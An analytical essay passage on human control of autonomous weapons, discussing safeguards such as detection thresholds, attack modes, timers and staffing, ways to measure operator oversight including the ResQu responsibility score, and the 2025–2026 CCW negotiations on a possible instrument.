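*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) is a joint study by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In it, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues divide safeguards into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and measures for how people and the machine interact. Puscas notes that a similar classification has since appeared in the Geneva talks. Participants in a 2019 workshop applied the scheme to fictional land, sea and air weapons, and no single combination of safeguards suited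 every case. Boulanin and colleagues argue that earlier decisions by designers or planners cannot replace the user's own judgement about a specific attack.

Applying this scheme to thresholds and defaults takes some inference, and armed forces rarely publish which of these safeguards their weapons have.

### Limits on the weapon

A cautious default, such as a strict threshold in consent mode, protects people from permissive settings that nobody chose. It also leads to missed targets, as at the strictest threshold in the worked example. If a gun is a ship's last defence against missiles, waiting for approval could get the crew killed. Designers could instead provide no default, so that the weapon does not start until someone enters a threshold and a mode. Someone would then have to choose the settings, although a crew in a hurry would probably reuse the last crew's.

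A timer could end emergency settings that nobody has a reason to change back. Boulanin and colleagues describe a related fail-safe that makes a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area when it malfunctions or exceeds its time or area limits. A timer on settings would be milder, for example returning an air defence battery to consent mode and a stricter threshold after two hours unless the commander renewed her order.

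In 2014, UNIDIR asked whether crews would switch back to the permissive setting each time the timer ran out. Some probably would, but a commander who saw twelve renewals in one day's log would know that a setting meant for emergencies had become the normal one. A timer that ran out during a raid would be a worse problem. Designers could make it wait until no attack is under way, but then a false track that stayed on the screen could keep the permissive setting in force. A warning ten minutes before the timer runs out seems safer.

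Limits on who may change a setting protect against a frightened or tired operator who turns up the sensitivity on her own. A rule could let anyone on duty make a setting stricter but allow only a commander to loosen it. This causes delays when the commander is out of reach, as headquarters largely was for the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. The commander could reduce the delay by permitting certain changes in advance for particular emergencies, such as a switch to veto mode against ballistic missiles if the radio fails. Stricter settings can also be dangerous on a ship under attack, so everyone on watch should see any change.

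Caps on where and how long a weapon can operate keep it near the situation its commander assessed, but they also shorten its reach and may let a mobile target escape. A cap on the number of attacks limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake. In the worked example, the system made 208 attacks in an hour at the lowest threshold in veto mode, and 189 of them were wrong. If it had to pause after ten attacks until someone had examined the results, it would stop within about three minutes, after roughly nine wrong attacks. Nine wrong attacks would still be terrible, and the pause helps only if someone can find out what the weapon hit. A salvo of 15 missiles could also sink a ship whose defensive system had to pause after ten attacks, so a navy would have to exempt incoming missiles or set the cap above the largest salvo it expects.

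States should also repeat their legal review when a setting materially changes how the weapon performs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Lowering the threshold only changes a number in the software, so the weapon does not look new, but it can multiply false alarms, as in the worked example, and this could easily change a lawyer's conclusion. A crew cannot wait weeks for a review during a war, so lawyers could examine a range of settings in the initial review. The software would then block any setting outside that range until they had reviewed it.

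Existing procedures may not catch such a change. According to Work, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy sets up a process in which senior leaders approve or reject new uses of autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve or supervise every attack. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to an imagined targeting programme and found no fixed mechanism for verifying that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before the programme moves from planning to execution.

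### Limits on the environment

The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR deep-water mine in 1979. Anchored to the seabed, it detected hostile submarines by sound and released a torpedo at them without a person approving each attack. Work judges that the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, and the mine did not attack surface ships. Only the last of these was a property of the weapon, and the others depended on where the Navy placed the mines and whom it told.

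Most areas are less empty than the deep sea, but armed forces can try to keep civilians out of them with fences, warnings or exclusion zones for ships and aircraft. Keeping civilians out, like narrowing the search, raises the base rate and so reduces false alarms at every threshold.

Much of the burden of an exclusion zone falls on civilians such as fishermen, who lose access to the sea, and farmers, who lose access to their fields. Warnings also tell the enemy where to expect a weapon. If a boat misses the warning, a crew who believe the zone is empty may be quicker to treat the boat as hostile than they would be without a zone. Boulanin and colleagues stress that such measures do not release attackers from their legal duty to judge each attack. They also expect it to be hard to reliably keep civilians out of populated areas, where the software is most likely to encounter objects that resemble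 targets.

### Measures for people and the machine together

An operator can correct only the settings she knows about, so her screen should show the current threshold and mode, who chose them and when, and when they expire. It should also explain the threshold in terms she can use, such as "about one in 17 of these objects is a real target" rather than "threshold 0.5". That proportion depends on a base rate that nobody knows exactly, so a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number. Boulanin and colleagues similarly suggest that interfaces could indicate how accurate their information is, perhaps with colours.

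A clear display of the attack mode might have prevented the loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003, if Hawley is right that the tactical director did not realise the batteries were still in automatic mode. But everything on a screen competes for the operator's attention. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system's reasoning add complexity, which can weaken human control. Operators also need training and repeated practice with the display, because their skills fade.

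Staffing should match the number of alerts. At the lowest threshold in the worked example, checking 321 declared targets for 30 seconds each would take about 2.7 hours of operator time every hour. Three operators could just manage this if the alerts arrived evenly, but they do not, so four would be safer. An army that cannot spare four people can raise the threshold instead.

Boulanin and colleagues report a different staffing formula, by Murphy and Burke, who studied military robots:

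people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The formula calls for one person per drone, one per payload, and a safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each therefore need 21 people, which would remove much of the economic reason for using them. Murphy and Burke found that errors go unnoticed with too few people and that coordination suffers with too many. But the formula leaves out the number of alerts, so it requires as many people on a quiet night as during a raid.

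People reviewing logs can find patterns that an operator cannot see during a single shift, although logs cannot stop an attack in progress. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor a system over time and redesign or recalibrate it. If a weapon keeps proposing farmers' lorries as targets, an operator can reject each one, but someone reviewing a month of logs can see the pattern and raise the threshold for proposing a target.

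According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this kind of later review needs a record of actions, not predictions. A weapon's log should include the settings in force, what the operator saw, what she did or did not do, and when. A drone that destroys itself has to transmit its log before the link ends. But an enemy who captures a log may learn the settings, and operators who fear an inquiry may start making decisions to protect themselves from blame.

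### Measuring what operators do

Badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control. A weapon could have every safeguard on paper and still produce this illusion, so someone has to measure what its operators do.

Time per decision is the easiest thing to measure. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and most logged decisions took four, the operators are not checking properly. Testers should look at the busiest minutes, since a daily average of 45 seconds can include four-second decisions during a raid. But long decision times prove little, because an operator can stare at a screen without examining anything. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that real scrutiny also becomes impossible if people cannot see the underlying data or if their institution rewards speed over verification. A better sign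 of scrutiny is that operators slow down when the evidence conflicts, which the students in Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment did not do.

Refusal rates are harder to interpret. An operator who refuses 10% of a system's proposals is refusing too many if the system is right 99% of the time, but far too few at the middle threshold of the worked example, where 83% of declared targets are false. Even without knowing the true share of false alarms, testers can check whether an operator refuses more often as the threshold is lowered, as a careful one should. In the example, the share of false alarms rises from 50% at the strictest threshold to 94% at the lowest, so an operator who refuses 10% of proposals at both is probably not checking them.

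Testers can also plant false targets among the real ones, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags to test their screeners. It is unclear whether any armed force does this with targeting systems. The tests need many planted targets. If an operator catches all of 20, testers can be 95% confident only that she would catch at least 86% of such targets. To show with the same confidence that she would catch at least 99%, they would need about 300 with no misses. They also have to plant valid targets, because an operator who refuses everything would pass a test that contained only false ones. Planted targets are best kept to simulators and exercises. On a live weapon they would distract the crew, and someone could be killed if the mechanism that stops the weapon from firing at them failed even once.

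These results hold only for the conditions of the test. A rested crew that gets one alert a minute may stop every planted error at a threshold of 1.5, but the same crew may miss most of them at a threshold of 0.5 on the fourth night of a raid. Trials should therefore use the threshold, attack mode, base rate and staffing that the army expects in combat. Such trials are slow and expensive when valid targets are rare, because testers must wait a long time to see enough of them.

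A useful trial would give the same recorded objects to the machine alone, to the operator alone and to both together. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is not just a formality. An article in The Parliament Magazine about the EU's AI Act calls for similar tests of whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct poor advice. If the operator and the machine together make as many wrong attacks as the machine alone, she is probably not adding much control. The trial should also include some messages that only the operator would receive, such as a radio message about a ceasefire, because leaving them out could underrate her.

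### A score for human responsibility

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a single number for how much an operator contributes to what a system does. They based it on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between attacking and not attacking has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely, about 0.29 bits if one is 95% likely, and 0 if one is certain.

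Let Y be the machine's advice and X the operator's action. If she has the final word on every attack, her responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of her action, H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains when we know the machine's advice, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of both together. The score is the share of the uncertainty about her action that remains when we know the advice. It is 0 if the advice completely determines her action and 1 if her action is independent of it.

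Suppose the machine recommends an attack half the time, and the operator follows either kind of advice equally often. She then attacks half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. If she follows the advice 95% of the time, the remaining entropy is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

and her score is 0.29. If she follows it 70% of the time, her score is about 0.88.

The score is seriously flawed as a test of control because it depends on how well the advice predicts her action, regardless of whether she was right to depart from it. The table assumes that the machine's advice is right 95% of the time, whether or not it recommends an attack.

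| Operator | Follows the advice | Score | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100% | 0 | 95% |
| Checks everything perfectly | 95% | 0.29 | 100% |
| Disobeys at random, one time in 20 | 95% | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Disobeys at random, three times in ten | 70% | 0.88 | 68% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 | 5% |

A perfect operator and a slightly random one get the same score, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score. If an army rewarded high scores, operators could earn them by refusing good advice.

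Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the score with 60 students. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory product was defective, while a red or green signal showed the machine's classification. The best possible figures in the table are for a person who combines her own information with the signal perfectly. (The paper misprints H(Y) in the formula's numerator as H(X).)

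| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Best possible: score | Students: score | Best possible: joint d′ | Students: joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with a d′ of 1 and a good machine had a responsibility score of 46%, almost four times the best value, but they did worse than the machine would have alone. They gave too much weight to their own poor view of the rectangles, so their extra responsibility, as the formula defines it, came largely from mistakes.

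The score is still useful for identifying operators who have almost no influence. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, it falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, even if she uses the advice perfectly and makes the final decision. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. Their conclusion seems right for an operator whose only task is to classify objects.

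Their calculations also show that a person can contribute through her values. If she weighs mistakes very differently from the designers, her score rises to between 40% and 50% even when the machine's d′ is three times hers, compared with less than 10% when she and the designers agree. A commander who cares much more about civilian deaths than the designers did would rightly overrule a machine that is better than she is at identifying targets.

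Douer and Meyer also find that consent mode and veto mode can produce the same score, because their model leaves out time. An operator who needs 30 seconds to decide has far less influence in veto mode with a ten-second countdown than in consent mode. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it may be of little use to accident investigators, who need to know about one event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) offers two measures for single past events, but investigators would need good logs to apply them to a weapon.

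Random disobedience would not earn a high score if testers measured how well the operator detects the machine's errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the person who oversees a system. If an operator refuses 80% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones, her d′, which measures how well she tells the two apart, is about 2.5. An operator who refuses 5% of all proposals at random has a d′ of 0, whatever her responsibility score under the entropy formula.

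No single score is enough, however, because high marks on other parts can hide a low mark for the power to override the system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* uses a weighted score for cyber weapons. In one of its examples, a system with 0.60 for override and full marks on everything else gets 0.88 in total. This passes the threshold of 0.875, although the override mark alone should have been about 0.93. The paper therefore requires a separate check of each part.

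### When there is no time or no link

Most of the safeguards take no time during an attack, because an army can choose defaults, review settings and design displays months earlier. Approvals, renewals and pauses after a set number of attacks do take time, and sometimes the crew doesn't have enough. Some people object that safeguards slow the response, and that this matters most when a defence faces more missiles than its crew can handle or when an enemy jams the radio links.

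If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each check takes 30 seconds, one operator can check only two. Boulanin and colleagues accept that people cannot supervise at this speed and propose stricter limits on the weapon and its environment to compensate. A ship could use veto mode only for fast objects on course to hit it, and consent mode for everything else.

Crews often keep the fast setting when there is no raid. Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, so crews could have returned to a slower setting between raids with little downside if they had enough warning of the next one. Software could also change the mode automatically when it counts many incoming objects, but then an enemy could use cheap decoys to trigger veto mode while friendly jets were nearby.

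Jamming is a harder problem because the enemy chooses when the operator loses contact. Boulanin and colleagues recommend planning for it with a fail-safe and limits on target types. They also point out that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its target area than when it is armed and searching there. An operator could therefore check the link just before the search begins and call the weapon back if the link is weak.

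If the weapon aborts its attack whenever it loses the link to its operator, a cheap jammer can defeat it, and soldiers who were counting on the attack may die. If it continues to search, nobody can correct a mistake. A state could reasonably accept that risk for a few minutes over an empty valley that contains only military radars. When the targets are people, Boulanin and colleagues think that a human supervisor or a human choice of target is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, because a fighter can surrender at any moment. An army that follows this advice cannot let such weapons search for people where the enemy can cut the link, even if the enemy lets its own weapons do so.

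## What do states agree and dispute about human control?

States agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and that complying with it requires some control and some human judgement. They disagree about how much control and judgement an attack needs, whether people can exercise them in advance, and whether new binding rules should require them. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, they gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. Their draft texts contain little about detection thresholds, attack modes or default settings.

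### A convention that any member can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Existing protocols include ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind the states that join it. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. Any single country can therefore prevent an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

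The consensus rule helps keep the main military powers in the talks, but it also gives each of them a veto. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping a majority of states from opening negotiations at the previous Review Conference, in December 2021. The conference agreed only to ten days of talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch suggested writing a treaty outside the CCW, as governments had done to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. No state could veto such a treaty, but the countries that develop the most autonomous weapons could refuse to join it.

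The talks began with informal meetings of experts, which the parties agreed to in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over, and in 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group held 30 days of formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft that delegates called the rolling text.

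The group officially adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026, but it was already Saturday according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). On Friday afternoon, the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could finish.

### What happened to the word "meaningful"

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The report that states adopted nine months later used the phrase "control and human judgement". Campaigners had asked for *meaningful human control* since 2013, and both official phrases differ slightly in meaning from that.

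"Meaningful" implies a minimum that every attack must meet, while "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary. Some variation is sensible, because a gun that defends a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone that searches a town. But "context-appropriate" leaves open who decides what is appropriate. A state could argue that a ten-second veto suits air defence, and the wording would not rule that out. Some observers saw this wording as a loss. A side event at the group's last session, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

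The final change replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". A reader can apply "human" to both nouns in the first phrase, but only the judgement is clearly human in the second. Bonnie Docherty, who spoke for Human Rights Watch (2026) on 1 September, had strongly recommended linking "human" to both. On a strict reading of the adopted phrase, software could supply the control as long as a person exercises judgement at some point. That reading is close to the American preference in 2018 for judgement over control.

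Other delegations read the phrase more generously. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the adoption, France states that the report reaffirms human control over autonomous systems. Italy described human judgement and control as "exercised directly or indirectly". Indirect control presumably includes limits and settings that people choose before an attack. If so, the report does not resolve the dispute over advance settings, because the sentence is acceptable both to states that think a commander can decide on an attack a day earlier and to states that want a person to approve each target.

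According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said hours before the adoption that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### Which weapons the text covers

The group's definition is more specific than its wording on control. It covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by an operator. Under the December draft, choosing target parameters explicitly did not count as such an intervention, so a weapon stayed within the definition even if an operator had set those parameters.

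The chair gave much the same answer on 4 September, when he recorded how the group understood the final definition. He distinguished a class of targets, within which the system finds the objects to attack, from a specific group of targets that people have determined, such as a particular formation. The definition covers weapons that choose targets within a class. A commander is therefore using an autonomous weapon if she orders an attack on any air defence radar in a valley, however carefully she set the limits, but apparently not if she fires a salvo at a line of tanks she has identified. The Pentagon draws a similar line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

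The chair also explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. The group considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A weapon's attack mode therefore seems irrelevant to whether it is covered. Aegis, for example, would probably fall within the definition even in consent mode, because it is capable of attacking without approval. This is useful because a state cannot exempt a weapon from the rules by promising to keep it in consent mode, a setting that a crew could change in seconds.

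The disadvantage is that the definition covers a great many weapons. Lundgren and Wood object to the phrase "in a way that results in loss of life", which is in the adopted text. Many systems that attack only objects can kill people, for example if debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. A broad definition is a problem mainly if the rules attached to it don't distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones, because states would then have a reason to keep the rules weak.

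The chair's explanation is evidence of how the group understood its text, but is not part of the text. States also agreed that the definition does not prejudge later understandings, so they can reopen it.

### What happened to the rules about settings

The December draft included several measures that affect settings. Under these measures, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. They should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission, and review later changes to a weapon that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and attacks targets. The draft also included provisions for understandable interfaces and for preventing and mitigating automation bias "as much as possible".

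Many of these provisions became weaker or disappeared in the last week. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" risked weakening existing duties. He had also changed a requirement that states ensure an understanding of the weapon to require only that the weapon *can* be understood, because he said understanding is difficult to ensure.

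That change matters for thresholds. If a manual lists the false-alarm rate for each threshold but the commander has never opened it, she does not understand the effects of her setting, even though they can be understood from the manual.

According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and other states insisted on more cuts before the adoption, removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the text from international law in general to IHL. A week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

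| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| A person sets the target parameters | The weapon stays within the definition | The same, on the chair's reading |
| The system changes its own mission parameters | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | No such limit, according to France |
| Later modifications of the weapon | States should review those that significantly affect targeting | Left for further talks, according to France and the United States |
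| Capabilities, limits and effects | States should ensure that they are understood | Use and effects must be understandable, according to the chair |
| Types of target, area, duration and number of attacks | States should limit them | Uncertain |
| Automation bias | States should mitigate it | Uncertain |

The rule on mission parameters probably disappeared in the final few hours. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still stating for the record that one paragraph did not forbid autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised. A week later, France listed limits on the system's power to change its mission parameters among the missing elements.

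The last two rows are uncertain because the public descriptions of the report are too general. The chair spoke of measures that specify how people exercise control, but Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The chair, Panama, France, Italy and the United States did not mention automation bias when they described the result. Anyone relying on either provision should check the adopted text, which the UN lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

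### Permissive settings that people choose

Even the December draft did not mention detection thresholds, attack modes or defaults. Its rule on mission parameters would have restricted what the machine could change but left people free to choose permissive settings. The air defence crew in the opening example chose the permissive settings and the software changed nothing, so nobody would have broken this rule.

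Limits on scale would help more, but they do not govern how the threshold is set either. In the worked example, a lower threshold multiplied false alarms even though the area, duration and types of target stayed the same. Only a cap on the number of attacks would have made a difference.

The best legal argument against a reckless setting probably comes from a more general provision in the December draft, which prohibited using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. If a commander lowers a threshold without estimating how many civilian objects the weapon will then attack, it is hard to see how she could anticipate its effects. The same argument applies to a default she never learned about. The adopted report still contains prohibitions, and this one was in the draft that the ICRC urged states in August to preserve. But although a lawyer can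 cite a general prohibition after an attack, it doesn't prompt anyone to check the setting beforehand.

A state might argue that a treaty should not set thresholds, because they are technical and differ between weapons, and armed forces have reasons to keep them secret. Fixing one number would make no sense, since the right threshold depends on the base rate and on what is at stake. A duty to record, understand and review such settings would avoid this problem, but no state is known to have proposed one.

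### The United States and Directive 3000.09

The United States and Russia oppose a new binding instrument because they think existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report published by ThePrint in March 2026. In Geneva, the United States also objected to wording that might present something as law when it is not. Its delegate noted on 3 September that states belong to different treaties, which makes precise wording important. The United States, for example, has never joined Additional Protocol I.

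After the adoption, the American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement. He wanted the talks to continue for several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions, and proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply IHL to autonomous weapons. Voluntary exchanges are one of the few settings in which an army might explain who may change a threshold, since it would not have to accept a rule about it, though critics could see these proposals as a way to talk indefinitely.

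US domestic policy rests on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Like "context-appropriate", the word "appropriate" sets no fixed level. Sari (2026) and a draft by Lundgren and Wood dated November 2026 both cite the version of 25 January 2023, so the Pentagon had probably not replaced it by then, although academic papers can miss a recent revision.

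The directive addresses settings only indirectly. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025) quotes its requirement that weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Weapons must also be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Because a test at one threshold provides little evidence about another, the directive could be read as requiring the Pentagon to test the whole range that crews may use. A less careful reading is that a weapon with a very low threshold has not failed when it attacks a tractor, because it operated according to its settings. The directive would be clearer if it treated a badly chosen threshold as a possible cause of unintended attacks.

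### Russia, China, Türkiye and India

Russia accepts that human control matters for compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes. A weapon that identifies targets better than a frightened soldier could spare civilians. Whether it does depends partly on its threshold and on who checks its targets, and under the Russian position other states would have no say in either.

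China's position is less clear. In 2021 it was one of 40 countries calling for new law, but it wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which would still let countries develop them. In September 2026 it supported further development of rules and a mandate that everyone could accept. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

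Türkiye was willing to join the consensus on the report but does not want it to become a step towards a treaty. Its delegate insisted that the word "must" in the report only reflects obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it said it would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations rather than the Protocol's. It also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. Without those, other states could hardly check what a given threshold does, although they could still ask for test results.

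India's objections concern timing and security. Its delegate argued that technology is changing quickly, that states face different threats, and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. India supported further structured talks in which states would also discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home. India, Russia and South Korea all warned against parallel sets of rules outside the CCW.

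### European states and the states that want a treaty

European governments have no common position. Austria wants binding rules soon and argued that another round of discussion would not solve what the group had failed to solve in its last week. It also warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. Switzerland wants a binding instrument too, but would accept a combination of legally and politically binding parts. This combination might suit weapon settings well, because a treaty could require that people understand and control a weapon's effects, and a political document that is easier to update could describe good practice for thresholds and defaults.

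France favours the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. It would accept a mandate to negotiate but was ready to settle for less. In 2025 France and Germany joined 40 other states in declaring that the draft was ready for negotiations. The United Kingdom did not sign, although it repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. The campaign group Article 36 complains about this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. In September 2026 the United Kingdom welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate with broad support.

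Support for negotiations has grown. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties to the CCW. That is about 55% of the parties, which would be enough if the CCW decided by majority vote. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but wants the talks to stay in the CCW, because holding them in several places could deepen divisions.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a treaty would achieve without the major military powers. Supporters can point to the landmine ban, which set a standard even though several large armies stayed out. But landmines are cheap weapons that many armies could give up, and a country that expects to fight an enemy with fast autonomous drones may be much less willing to accept limits that the enemy has refused.

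### What the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want

The ICRC asked for two additions in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians and fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

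The second addition would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military objective, so a decision to target tanks stays valid for longer.

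Earlier versions of the draft contained this restriction, but the July 2026 version did not. The restriction would remove many of the hardest cases for advance settings, but it would not prevent mistakes in recognising objects. A weapon that may attack only tanks can still attack a tractor with a long boom if its threshold is low enough. The ICRC's other demands address this problem better. It wanted to keep the requirements that weapons be tested in realistic and variable environments and that their targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable. According to Human Rights Watch, states then deleted the references to predictability and reliability.

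Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. But Stop Killer Robots (2026) presented the group's draft as a basis for negotiations even though it contained no ban on targeting people, and Human Rights Watch thought that stronger provisions could wait until states were negotiating. This was risky, because delegations that weakened the text in September can do so again, but demanding everything at once would probably have failed.

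### The votes in New York and Geneva

States blocked by the consensus rule in Geneva can take the issue to the UN General Assembly's First Committee in New York, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority. Its resolutions do not bind states. In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots reported that a similar resolution received 156 votes in 2025.

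The 163 votes are more than twice the number of states (76) that had said they were ready to negotiate in Geneva. This is partly because some UN members do not belong to the CCW, and partly because governments can vote for a general appeal much more easily than they can commit to a particular text and timetable.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

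Countries at UN talks agreed that a group of governmental experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The article cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which reported that a majority supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed it.

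The choice of the verb "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners fear, because experts who elaborate an instrument have to propose, debate and agree on its wording, which is hard to distinguish from negotiating. In 2021 the parties also used "elaborate", but only for "possible measures", so an instrument is at least a more definite goal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument remained possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

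The more serious problem is that the final instrument also requires consensus, so any party can block it or accept it only as a political declaration. Both the states that insisted on cuts in September and those that want a treaty know this. In 2028, the states that want a treaty may have to choose between a weak text that includes the major powers and a stronger one outside the CCW.

States could still address settings in the text during these two years. France and the United States both said the legal review of modified weapons was still unresolved. If states agreed that lowering a detection threshold or switching from consent to veto mode can count as a modification, such changes would need a legal review, and no state would have to publish its settings.
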